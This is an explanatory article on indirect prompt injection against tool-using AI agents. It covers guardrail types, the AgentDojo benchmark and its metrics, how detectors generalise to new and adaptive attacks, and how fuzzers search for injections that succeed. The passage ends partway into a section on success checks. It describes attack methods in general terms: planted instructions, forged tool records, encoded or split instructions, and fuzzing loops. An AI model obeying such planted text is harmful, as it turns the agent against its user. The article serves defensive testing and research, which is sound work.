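# Do prompt-injection guardrails in AI agents hold against new attacks? Evidence, fuzzing and testing before release

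## AI agents, injected instructions and the guardrails against them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a browser, an email account or a code shell. Much of what it reads, such as web pages, incoming mail, shared files and calendar invitations, comes from people its user has never met. If one of those people writes an instruction into the text, the agent may carry it out as though the user had asked for it. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop an injection from succeeding, whether in the prompt, the model, a separate filter or the surrounding software.

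### The agent loop

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an assistant that can read a calendar and send email. The user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss. The model reads this request together with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. It then produces a tool call to read today's calendar. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the resulting list of appointments to the model's input. The model reads the full input again and produces its next action, an email to the boss. The run ends when the model produces a reply without a tool call.

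He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the same loop as a formula. Before step *t* the model has the context

*Hₜ* = (*s*, *u*, *a₁* … *aₜ₋₁*, *o₁* … *oₜ₋₁*)

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's task, each *a* an earlier action of the agent and each *o* an observation, meaning whatever a tool returned. The next action, *aₜ*, depends on everything in the bracket.

The developer wrote *s* and the user wrote *u*, but the observations can come from anyone, and they reach the model in the same stream of text as the rest. Formatting marks show where a tool's output begins, but the model processes these marks as more text, and nothing forces it to treat what follows them only as data. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, attribute this partly to instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because it teaches a model to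 follow instructions anywhere in its input. So if a stranger sends an invitation with an instruction in its description, the instruction arrives in *o₁* and may affect *a₂*. It also stays in the context for the rest of the run, so an agent can ignore it at step 2 and still act on it at step 5.

The damage an injection can do depends on the agent's tools. In their survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish retrieval tools, which fetch information, from execution tools, which change something, such as by sending a message, writing a file or running a command. An injection usually enters through a retrieval tool and does its harm through an execution tool.

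### Where the idea came from, and why it is not a jailbreak

The name dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, obeyed an order inside the passage instead of translating it. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. There a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and a visitor who types a fragment of a command gets it executed. Programmers solved that problem by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison hoped for the same from language models, and then added a note in April 2023 that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on their current architecture. (The pattern is older than databases. Chen and colleagues trace it to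 payphones, where a caller with a toy whistle could make free calls because the network sent its control tones down the same line as the voice.)

In these first cases the attacker was usually the person typing, but Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that it could be someone else. An attacker can put the instruction on a web page that a model might retrieve, or email it to an inbox that a model reads. The text can be invisible to a human visitor and still reach the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. They argued that for a model with access to tools, reading untrusted text comes close to running untrusted code. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this attack "agent hijacking" when it targets agents, in its technical post *Strengthening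 AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025).

Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking need different defences, though people often group them together. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the model's maker has forbidden, so the model can refuse without harming an honest user. In an indirect injection, the user is honest and the task is legitimate. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction, keep reading the material around it, and finish the task. If it stops altogether, the attack fails but the user's task is left unfinished.

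A planted instruction can look harmless. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to some account, which is routine if it comes from the user but theft if it comes from a document. A filter that looks for harmful content will miss this request because the harm depends on who is making it. They also note that injection can happen by accident, when a model too readily acts on a sentence written for human readers.

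An agent can't solve the problem of injected instructions by ignoring everything in the returned content that reads like an instruction, because it may need some of that text to do its task. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file wants it to take the amount and the account number from that file. The agent has to use these details without letting other text in the file change the task, and it is not always easy to tell the two apart.

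### Four kinds of guardrail

The easiest guardrail to add is more text in the prompt. Hines and colleagues tried telling GPT-3.5 Turbo not to follow instructions in a document and saw almost no benefit. Their own method, spotlighting, alters the untrusted text so that the model can recognize where it came from. In the weakest version, the developer puts special symbols before and after the document and tells the model to obey nothing between them. A stronger version, datamarking, replaces every space with a symbol, so that the mark runs through the whole document. The strongest version encodes the document in a scheme such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and has the model decode it.

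Hines and colleagues, all at Microsoft, tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, putting symbols at both ends of each document roughly halved the share whose instruction the model followed. Datamarking reduced the share to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo became much worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text first, though GPT-4 could mostly handle the decoding.

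Spotlighting requires the developer to know which text is untrusted, and the model to detect the mark on that text and follow the sentence in the prompt that explains it. Nobody has to recognise an attack. It is less clear whether the model uses the mark that way. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of protecting its own assistant, inserting a marker every eight characters into incoming emails worked mainly by breaking up the words that triggered the model. If so, the protection depends on the attacker's wording, and Google's engineers expected it to be weak in some languages.

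A second approach is to train the model to ignore injected instructions. StruQ divides the input into a prompt and data with reserved separators, and a front end removes anything in the data that imitates a separator. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples whose data contains an extra instruction that the correct answer ignores. SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping group, pairs each input containing an injected instruction with a good answer, which responds to the real instruction, and a bad one, which responds to the injected one. Training makes the good answer more probable relative to the bad one, using the original model as a reference to limit how far the new model drifts from it.

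OpenAI's version, described in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), ranks the developer's system message above the user's message, and both above tool output. A lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher ones is "aligned", and the model should follow it. One that conflicts with them or is unrelated to them is "misaligned", and the model should ignore it if possible and refuse only if it can't otherwise continue. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen misaligned instructions. For simplicity, they treated every instruction in web pages and tool output as misaligned. The trained model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily.

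A trained model has to recognise which channel a piece of text came through, and act on that even when the text is persuasive. It relies on the surrounding software to put the text in the right channel. Training may also teach the model to use an easier cue that happened to correlate with the channel in the training examples, instead of the channel itself. This has happened, with bad results that are described below.

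A detector is a separate classifier that, like a virus scanner, checks incoming content and labels it as an injection or as harmless. One public example is Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small model that labels text "benign" or "malicious" and comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. It reads at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer documents and scan each piece. Microsoft's Prompt Shields can scan both user input and tool output, and the developer chooses whether a positive result blocks the content or only adds a note to the record.

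Here the guardrail has to recognise the attack, and Meta trained its classifier on a large collection of known ones. A detector that sees only the text, without the user's task, has little basis for judging it, because the same words, such as the fifty-dollar request, might be an attack in one place and ordinary business in another. Kim and colleagues attribute many false alarms to the lack of a sharp definition of an unsafe instruction. Microsoft's advice for false alarms includes exempting trusted sources from the scan, which is sensible enough, but someone then has to decide which sources to trust.

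The last kind, the system-level defence, limits what the agent can do with untrusted content instead of trying to recognise attacks. The simplest form is to restrict the agent's permissions. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the model choose the tools it would need before it read any outside data, and switched off the rest. An agent asked only to summarise emails then can't send one. This defence fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, or when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack.

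Another guardrail is to have the agent ask the user before any sensitive action. In theory this stops every attack the user can spot, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that an agent that keeps asking saves its user little work.

The more ambitious designs separate control from data. In the schedule example, before the agent opens the calendar, it can fix its plan to read today's entries and email them to one specified address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry then can't add a step or change the recipient, though it can still change what the email says. The dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, goes further. One model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text and extracts what is needed. The system stores the result in a named variable, which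 the first model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents.

Information-flow control labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret, and fixed rules determine which tool calls are allowed based on those labels (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), works this way and completed a wide range of tasks with what its developers call a modest loss in utility.

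All of these designs require information about where each piece of data came from and which actions matter, and someone has to write the rules correctly. Because the designs don't rely on recognizing attacks, they have a large advantage against new ones. But they protect only what the rules cover. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one hotel's listing contains an instruction to recommend that hotel, the agent can follow the instruction without exceeding its permissions.

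(The literature does not sort guardrails consistently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, for instance, file detectors under system-level defences. The difference that matters for new attacks is whether a guardrail has to recognise the attack, and on that point a detector and a permission system have almost nothing in common.)

### AgentDojo and the three measures

Since 2024, researchers have usually compared guardrails on AgentDojo, a shared set of tasks and attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants the agent to do. Pairing each user task with each injection task in the same setting gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases. In each case,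 the software inserts the attack where a stranger's text could plausibly appear, such as the body of an email, and the agent attempts the user's task.

Ordinary code then determines what happened, mostly by comparing the simulated inbox or bank account before and after. Many other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. However, code checks only the conditions someone wrote down. One travel attack counted as successful only if the agent both booked the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailed out the user's personal information. It scored 0% against GPT-4o, although the agent often did one of the two, which a user would not consider a failed attack.

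AgentDojo is dated in some respects. In 2024 no model could solve more than two thirds of its tasks even without an attacker, but Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, list Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 92.8%. CAISI fixed bugs in it and added injection tasks with more serious consequences, such as running a program from an untrusted address. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairings at over 900. AgentDojo is still in standard use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it as the main test for 13 models from six providers. Some researchers now add a second benchmark. *StepGuard* (2026) also uses AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes some helpful third-party instructions, so a guardrail can't do well by having the agent ignore all third-party instructions.

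Such a test produces three numbers. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of security cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite the attack. Definitions of this last measure differ slightly. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent also did nothing the attacker wanted, while He and colleagues count it whenever the agent completed the user's task. An agent that pays the user's bill and then the attacker's would therefore count only under the second definition.

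Attack success rate (ASR) can mean the share of single attempts that work or the share of cases in which at least one of several attempts works. The second figure can be much higher. When CAISI tried five injection tasks once each, the average ASR was 57%. With 25 tries at each task, the average rose to 80%.

A low ASR can also mean that the agent is bad at completing tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. In an invented example that includes the extreme case, three agents take a test with 10 user tasks and 4 injection tasks, which combine into 40 security cases.

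| Invented agent | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its work, sometimes obeys an injection | 6 of 40 (15%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Refuses every request | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Works, but halts at anything suspicious | 0 of 40 (0%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

The second agent has a perfect ASR but is too unhelpful to use. The third agent's flaw is harder to notice because its ASR and benign utility are both good. Only the last column shows that anyone who can get a suspicious sentence into the user's inbox can stop the agent from working.

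In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues applied the original SecAlign training to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Its attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 0%, but its benign utility, the share of tasks it completes when not under attack, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had nearly always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model answered it with an empty message. When Chen and colleagues instead put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning and used the model's own answers as training examples, benign utility rose to 84.5%, with an ASR of 1.9%. They measured that ASR on attacks written in advance, and they say stronger attacks adapted to the target still get through.

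## What it means for a guardrail to generalise

Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate of 1.9% was measured on one fixed set of injections. A developer also needs to know how the model will do on injections that nobody has written yet. A guardrail generalises if it works on attacks that differ from the ones its makers used to build or tune it. How well it works depends on how the attacks differ. For example, a guardrail can stop a known attack with a few words changed but fail on one that shares almost nothing with known attacks.

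### How an attack can be new

The smallest change to an attack is new wording. He et al. point out that two injections can share almost no words and still redirect the agent in the same way. Detectors can do fairly well against this kind of change. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies injections that take effect only under some condition and can be assembled from interchangeable parts. Its detector, DeFuse, was trained on injections built from 70% of the parts and tested on injections built from the other 30%. It caught 88.0% of the test injections, with false alarms on 4.7% of harmless documents.

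Attacks that use a new technique are harder to detect. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built 5,441 synthetic prompts and kept three techniques out of the training set: disguising an instruction by encoding or respelling it, splitting it into pieces, and writing it in another language. A detector trained on the rest scored 100% on a random sample from the training pool, but 75.5% on a test set that included the withheld techniques. It caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the disguised ones.

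Akhi then added 24 examples of disguised and split instructions to the training set. Accuracy on a mix of harmless prompts and the remaining attacks of those two kinds rose from 66.7% to 96.5%, and the gain held for templates that the 24 examples had not used. But the retrained detector correctly passed only 9.3% of the harmless encoded text that Akhi tested, down from 92.0%, a drop that a test containing only attacks would have missed. The training data contained no harmless encoded text, so the detector had learned to treat encoding itself as the attack.

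Results are better on a narrower problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) withheld each of four families of attack in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average, with no false alarms. Each withheld family used a new technique, but all four try to make a model reveal its system prompt, and this shared goal probably made the attacks easier to detect.

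The same instruction can also enter by a new route, such as an email, an image or a tool's output. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tested public detectors on the tool outputs that an agent reads. At their default settings, the detectors caught many injections but wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a tool's message confirming that a password had been updated. When the researchers adjusted the detectors to keep false alarms at 1%, almost every injection got through. Yet at that false-alarm rate, PIGuard caught nearly every injection in BIPIA, an older benchmark that hides them in material such as emails and tables. Detectors built for agents had the opposite problem, catching most of the AgentDojo injections but missing most of BIPIA's.

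An attack may be new because the attacker has a new goal. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies injections along nine dimensions, separates those that change which action the agent takes from those that change only an action's details, such as the recipient or the amount. Fixing the agent's plan in advance does little to stop an attacker who only wants to change the amount of a payment the user requested. Another dimension is whether the injection tries to alter what the agent remembers for later tasks, in which case the harm may come long after any test has ended.

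Finally, the agent can be new. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on other models too, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A good result on one model therefore may not hold for another.

Whether an attack is new depends on what the guardrail was trained on. A public detector from the company ProtectAI caught all 300 disguised instructions in Akhi's test set, most of which Akhi's own detector had missed. This is probably because the ProtectAI detector's training data had covered such tricks, but it also flagged 88% of Akhi's harmless encoded prompts. If a vendor doesn't publish its training data, an outsider can't tell whether a detector that passes a test has generalised or was trained on similar attacks.

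### Attackers who get to revise

Most of these tests used attacks written in advance. Researchers call stronger attacks "adaptive", but they use the word in two senses, which He and colleagues name separately. A *defence-adaptive* attacker knows which guardrail is in place and designs the attack around it. An *iterative-adaptive* attacker tries an injection, observes what the agent does, revises the injection and tries again. An attacker can be both. A *static* attacker places a prewritten text once, without revising it in response to what the agent does. In He and colleagues' own tests, the iterative attacks had about 250 attempts at each pair of user task and injection task.

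An attack can be new to a guardrail and still be static. A set of unseen static attacks is a sample of what people happened to write, whereas an adaptive attacker needs only one injection that works. If a guardrail stops 99% of unseen attacks, and each of 250 attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts aren't independent. Variations on an idea that doesn't work tend to fail together, which helps the defender, but an attacker who learns from failures does better than one who guesses.

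Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, gives a small example from his own open-source tool. One of its detectors compares incoming text with known attacks and allows for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none when the attacker knew which synonyms it allowed for and rewrote the attacks accordingly. A second detector, which looks for changes of writing style within a document, went from catching every attack to catching none when the attacks were designed around a known blind spot. The tool's full set of detectors still caught all 20 of those attacks. That is mildly encouraging, but the attacks targeted only one detector, so they don't show how the full set would perform against attacks designed to evade it.

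Some protection carries over to new attacks. *CoDeL* (2026) trained a defender against attacks that evolved alongside it, then tested it without further training on AutoDojo and ASPI, two collections that adapt their injections to the defence being tested. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI. Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate on AutoDojo was 18.9%, roughly ten times its rate for attacks written in advance, though those two figures come from different papers and are only loosely comparable. Both collections build on AgentDojo, where CoDeL's defender had trained, so it faced new attacks in a familiar setting.

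### Random splits and held-out datasets

The usual way to test a detector is to collect examples of attacks and harmless text, train it on a random portion and test it on the rest. Most test examples then closely resemble something in the training set. In Akhi's random split, 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt. A stricter method is to withhold an entire technique or dataset from training, so that the detector is tested on examples that other people collected in another format and for another purpose.

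In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, applied the stricter method to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Some datasets contained indirect injections in emails, tables, code or tool responses. Others contained jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, or only harmless text such as business emails and ordinary questions. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a larger one of the same type, which left 17. He then trained a detector on 16 of them, tested it on the seventeenth, and repeated this until each dataset had served once as the test.

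The detector was simple. A language model read the text, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) used the model's internal values at the end of the user's message to estimate how likely the text was to be malicious. Fomin measured its performance mainly by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

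With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the model, the detector's AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. This means that, given one attack and one benign prompt, it ranked them wrongly about one time in 250 with random splits and about one time in 11 with held-out datasets. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other models and found drops of 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The results behind the average vary widely between datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a collection of poisoned tool responses, when it had not trained on that collection. It caught 71.4% of those in LLMail, a collection of emails. When Fomin built the same kind of detector on a small Qwen model, it caught none of the InjecAgent injections. The random-split scores could not have predicted these differences, because they exceeded 0.99 for every model.

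False alarms were just as uneven. The detector flagged 6.8% of harmless text overall, but only 0.4% of one collection of ordinary questions and instructions, and 17.4% of the business emails. A mail assistant with this guardrail would stop at about one harmless email in six. Raising the threshold for an alarm from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced false alarms, at the price of missing more attacks. Fomin also ran several ready-made detectors on the same material:

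| Detector | Indirect injections caught | False alarms on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Fomin's, threshold 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Fomin's, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 3.7% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| deepset v2 | over 99.9% | 82.4% |

The last two rows cover a slightly different mix of injections. The deepset detector's result looks excellent only if the last column is ignored. When asked directly whether a text was an attack, Llama-3.1-8B caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on how the question was worded. With the wording that caught 93%, it also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

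One possible reason scores fall so much on a new dataset is that detectors learn to recognise where a sample came from. Fomin found that a classifier could identify the source dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five only harmless text, so recognising the source is often enough to classify a sample correctly. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text. Removing the 14 features Fomin had identified as shortcuts hardly changed the score, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

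Fomin also withheld all three indirect-injection datasets at once. Average accuracy on them was 61.6%, against 62.3% when each was withheld alone, so training on two of the datasets barely helped the detector with the third, on average. Accuracy on LLMail was 9.9 points higher when the other two were also withheld. These results suggest that the detector had not learned what an injection is.

The study's overall figures mix injections with jailbreaks and harmful requests, which are different problems. The gap would also change with the choice of datasets. All of the attacks were static, and Fomin warns that a detector with a small gap might still fail against someone trying to evade it.

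A detector also has to generalise to new harmless text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts resembling its training data. It flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts chosen from public collections because they discussed security, instructions or similar subjects. Even at the best threshold that kept detection high on familiar data, the false-alarm rate on these prompts averaged 22.6%. Adding harmless training examples that resembled attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style, but most of those on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts to be difficult, so 31% is not a forecast for everyday traffic, though such false alarms would matter a good deal to a company whose staff regularly write about security.

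### Attacks outside the guardrail's job

Some attacks succeed because a guardrail failed to generalise, and others because it was never designed to stop them. The user is no better off in the second case, but the remedy is different. More training examples may help a detector that misses a new technique, while an attack it wasn't designed to detect may need another guardrail.

An injection may contain only false data and no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied text that imitates the structure of a tool's output, so that the model treats part of a stranger's message as a trusted record, such as the name of an email's sender. The agent still does what the user asked, but uses the attacker's false data. Choi and colleagues added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2.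 These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the benchmark's ordinary injections, which contain instructions.

GPT-5.2's training against injected instructions appears to have worked, but it gave almost no protection against this attack. Such training teaches a model to separate instructions from data, but not which data to believe. The 49.1% is therefore better described as the result of an attack the training wasn't designed to stop than as a failure to generalise. The same is largely true of a guardrail that uses a second model to check whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It approved 94 of the 108 attacks, which was in a sense correct, since the actions did fit the request.

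The verdict on detectors is less clear. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108. Choi and colleagues attribute this to its training, which covered instructions and not forged records. But the detector's labels are "benign" and "malicious", and a developer could fairly expect "malicious" to include a forged sender. (It also flagged only 34.9% of the ordinary injections, which are squarely within its job.)

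System-level defences did better, but not in every configuration. One of them, CaMeL, builds on the dual-model design. With that design alone, 25.0% of the attacks succeeded, because the second model extracted the wrong values and passed them on. When CaMeL also tracked where every piece of data had come from and applied its strictest rules, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% without the defence. A less strict setting let 23.1% of attacks through, which Choi and colleagues traced to a bug that dropped the labels from untrusted data. The bug made CaMeL fail at its own job, but that failure had nothing to do with generalisation.

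Some false data comes with a request. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents, using planted text which said that some information was wrong and needed changing. This worked nearly every time on most models, and almost half the time on the most resistant one, Claude Sonnet. Because the text includes a request, a guardrail against injected instructions should stop it, and missing it counts as a failure to generalise. A plain lie in a document, such as an invented job on a CV, contains no request and doesn't imitate anything, so no guardrail against injection could be expected to catch it.

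A different problem arises when harmful text is encrypted during scanning and becomes readable only later, as in an attack on the chatbot Grok discussed below. *The Devil is in the Context* has a category for instructions that a reviewer must translate, decode or reconstruct to understand, but it matters whether the reviewer can do so. Anyone can undo a standard encoding, so a detector that misses an encoded instruction, as Akhi's did, has failed to generalise. But a detector can't recognise an encrypted instruction without the key. It could block everything unreadable, with the false alarms that Akhi measured, or the developer could scan again after decryption. If the developer scans only once, before decryption, the fault lies in where the detector sits, and more training won't fix it.

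The same attack is a fairer test of other guardrails. A model trained to ignore instructions in tool output eventually reads the decrypted text, so if it follows the instructions there, it has failed to generalise. A system that tracks the origin of data doesn't need to read the text, provided that the text keeps its "untrusted" label after decryption.

PIGuard's trouble with tool outputs looks like a failure to generalise, since the injections were of a familiar kind and only their setting had changed. Whether it is one depends on what the detector is for. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models on long tasks, found that safety classifiers designed for chat transferred poorly to injections planted in an agent's environment. Fomin notes that Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard cannot even represent the descriptions of tools that an agent works with. A filter that misses such injections has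 failed if its maker offers it for agents. If the maker offers it for chat, the mistake belongs to whoever installed it in front of an agent. The maker has to state the filter's job before the test, because almost any failure can be explained away afterwards by describing the job more narrowly.

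## How an agent is fuzzed

Once the maker of a guardrail has stated what the guardrail should do, someone has to look for attacks that get past it. Writing attacks by hand is slow, so researchers have borrowed fuzzing from software testing. A fuzzer is a program that generates many inputs, runs them against a target and uses the results to choose the next ones.

### From stray characters to planted text

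Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) coined the name for fuzzing in *An empirical study of the reliability of UNIX utilities*. One of them had been working from home over a phone line on a rainy night, and noise on the line kept adding stray characters to the commands. They were surprised that this crashed programs, so they tried it on purpose. According to *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a course chapter on the study, they fed random characters to 88 programs on six versions of UNIX. On every version, they could crash at least a quarter of the programs.

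They counted a program as failing if it crashed or hung. No program should do either, whatever its input, so they didn't need to know the correct output.

Most programs reject purely random input early, so the code further in never runs. Later fuzzers therefore measure code coverage, meaning how much of the program's code the tests have run. In the usual method, described in *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the fuzzer starts from a few example inputs, changes them at random, and keeps any changed input that makes the program take a new branch. Inputs that reach new code also get more of the later changes, an allowance that fuzzing researchers call "energy" (*NeuronFuzz*, 2026). OSS-Fuzz, a widely used service that fuzzes this way, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 open-source projects.

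For an agent, the input is text that a stranger could have planted, such as a product review. The fuzzer has a language model rewrite this text, because changing random characters would produce gibberish that the agent would ignore. The fuzzer then looks for an unwanted action instead of a crash. An agent can pay a thief without crashing, so the tester has to decide in advance which action counts as unwanted and write a rule that detects it. This rule is the success check, which software testers call an oracle.

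Nobody has found a good substitute for code coverage when fuzzing agents. In ordinary software, each branch tends to correspond to a different behaviour, so reaching a new branch suggests that an input has triggered new behaviour. An agent's behaviour comes mostly from the model, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can run the same surrounding code whether it reads a file or overwrites one.

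Their own fuzzer, VeriGrey, logs every tool the agent calls, with the arguments, and keeps a planted text for further rewriting if it led to a new sequence of calls. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with a limit of 100 agent runs per task. With GPT-4.1 as the model, the fuzzer achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals at least once, compared with 59.6% without the tool-call feedback. The feedback helped most with the goals that AgentDojo rates as hard, where success fell from 43.3% to 21.6% without it. The style of rewriting mattered more, as the overall figure fell to 44.0% when Zhang and colleagues stopped telling the rewriting model to connect the planted text with the user's task.

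Tool calls are a useful guide, but a tester can't use them to measure how much of an agent's behaviour the tests have covered. Because VeriGrey logs arguments, opening one file and opening another count as different sequences, and there is no limit to the number of possible sequences. Without a total, a tester can't calculate a coverage percentage for an agent the way a software tester can report that the tests have run 80% of a program's branches.

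Another candidate is the model's internal activity. Researchers have long measured which neurons a set of tests activates in small networks, but *RACC* (2026) describes these measures as impractical for something as large as a language model. RACC instead tracks a few directions in the model's internal values that correspond to safety concepts. This requires access to those values, which an outsider testing a commercial agent doesn't have.

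Ordinary code coverage is still worth measuring for the software around the model, where permission checks and filters are usually found. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the existing tests of ten agents. In eight of them, the tests ran a smaller share of the lines that deal with the model than of the project as a whole, and they were poor at catching bugs that researchers had deliberately put there. Better tests of such code might catch bugs like the one that made CaMeL drop its "untrusted" labels.

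### The loop, with a harmless link

Suppose a developer wants to test a browser agent that summarises product pages. The developer copies a page and adds a marker link that leads nowhere and is unrelated to the summary. An agent doing its job has no reason to click it. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) describes a fuzzer built around such a link.

The fuzzer starts with a set of examples called seeds, usually known injections with blanks for the user's task and the attacker's goal. It picks a seed, has a language model vary it, and plants the result in the page. Then it runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with imitation websites and disposable accounts. The sandbox protects real people from attacks that work. It also lets the fuzzer reset everything between runs, since an agent that deleted an account in one run can't delete it again in the next.

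After each run, the success check looks for a click on the marker link. The fuzzer records the result, uses it to choose what to vary next, and repeats the process until the budget runs out. Six invented runs show what the check can and can't detect:

| Run | What the agent did | Link check | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote the summary and ignored the planted text | No click | The attack failed |
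| 2 | Warned the user about the page and stopped | No click | The attack failed, but so did the task |
| 3 | Announced that it would open the link, then ran out of time | No click | The attack partly worked |
| 4 | Clicked the link, then wrote the summary | Click | The attack worked |
| 5 | Clicked every link on the page, as it also does on clean pages | Click | The agent is careless, but the planted text made no difference |
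| 6 | Left the link alone but repeated a false claim from the planted text | No click | The planted text did harm that the check doesn't cover |

A fuzzer that records only clicks can't distinguish run 1 from run 3, although the text in run 3 came much closer to working and would be better to vary. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) warn in *AgentVigil* that with so little feedback, fuzzing can turn into random search. Better designs give the fuzzer more feedback, such as the agent's tool calls, which VeriGrey uses, or the agent's own explanation of what it was doing.

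The attack success rate (ASR) rises with the number of attempts, so a fuzzer's figure means little without its attempt budget. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* uses a measure called Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts works. VeriGrey's 70.7% is a broadly similar measure, so it isn't comparable with an ASR from single attempts.

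(A model trained by reinforcement learning can do the attacker's part of this loop, and so can a team of people. Later sections deal with both.)

### Deciding whether an attack worked

For the link check, ordinary software records what the agent did and applies a fixed rule, as in AgentDojo, so the same record always produces the same verdict.

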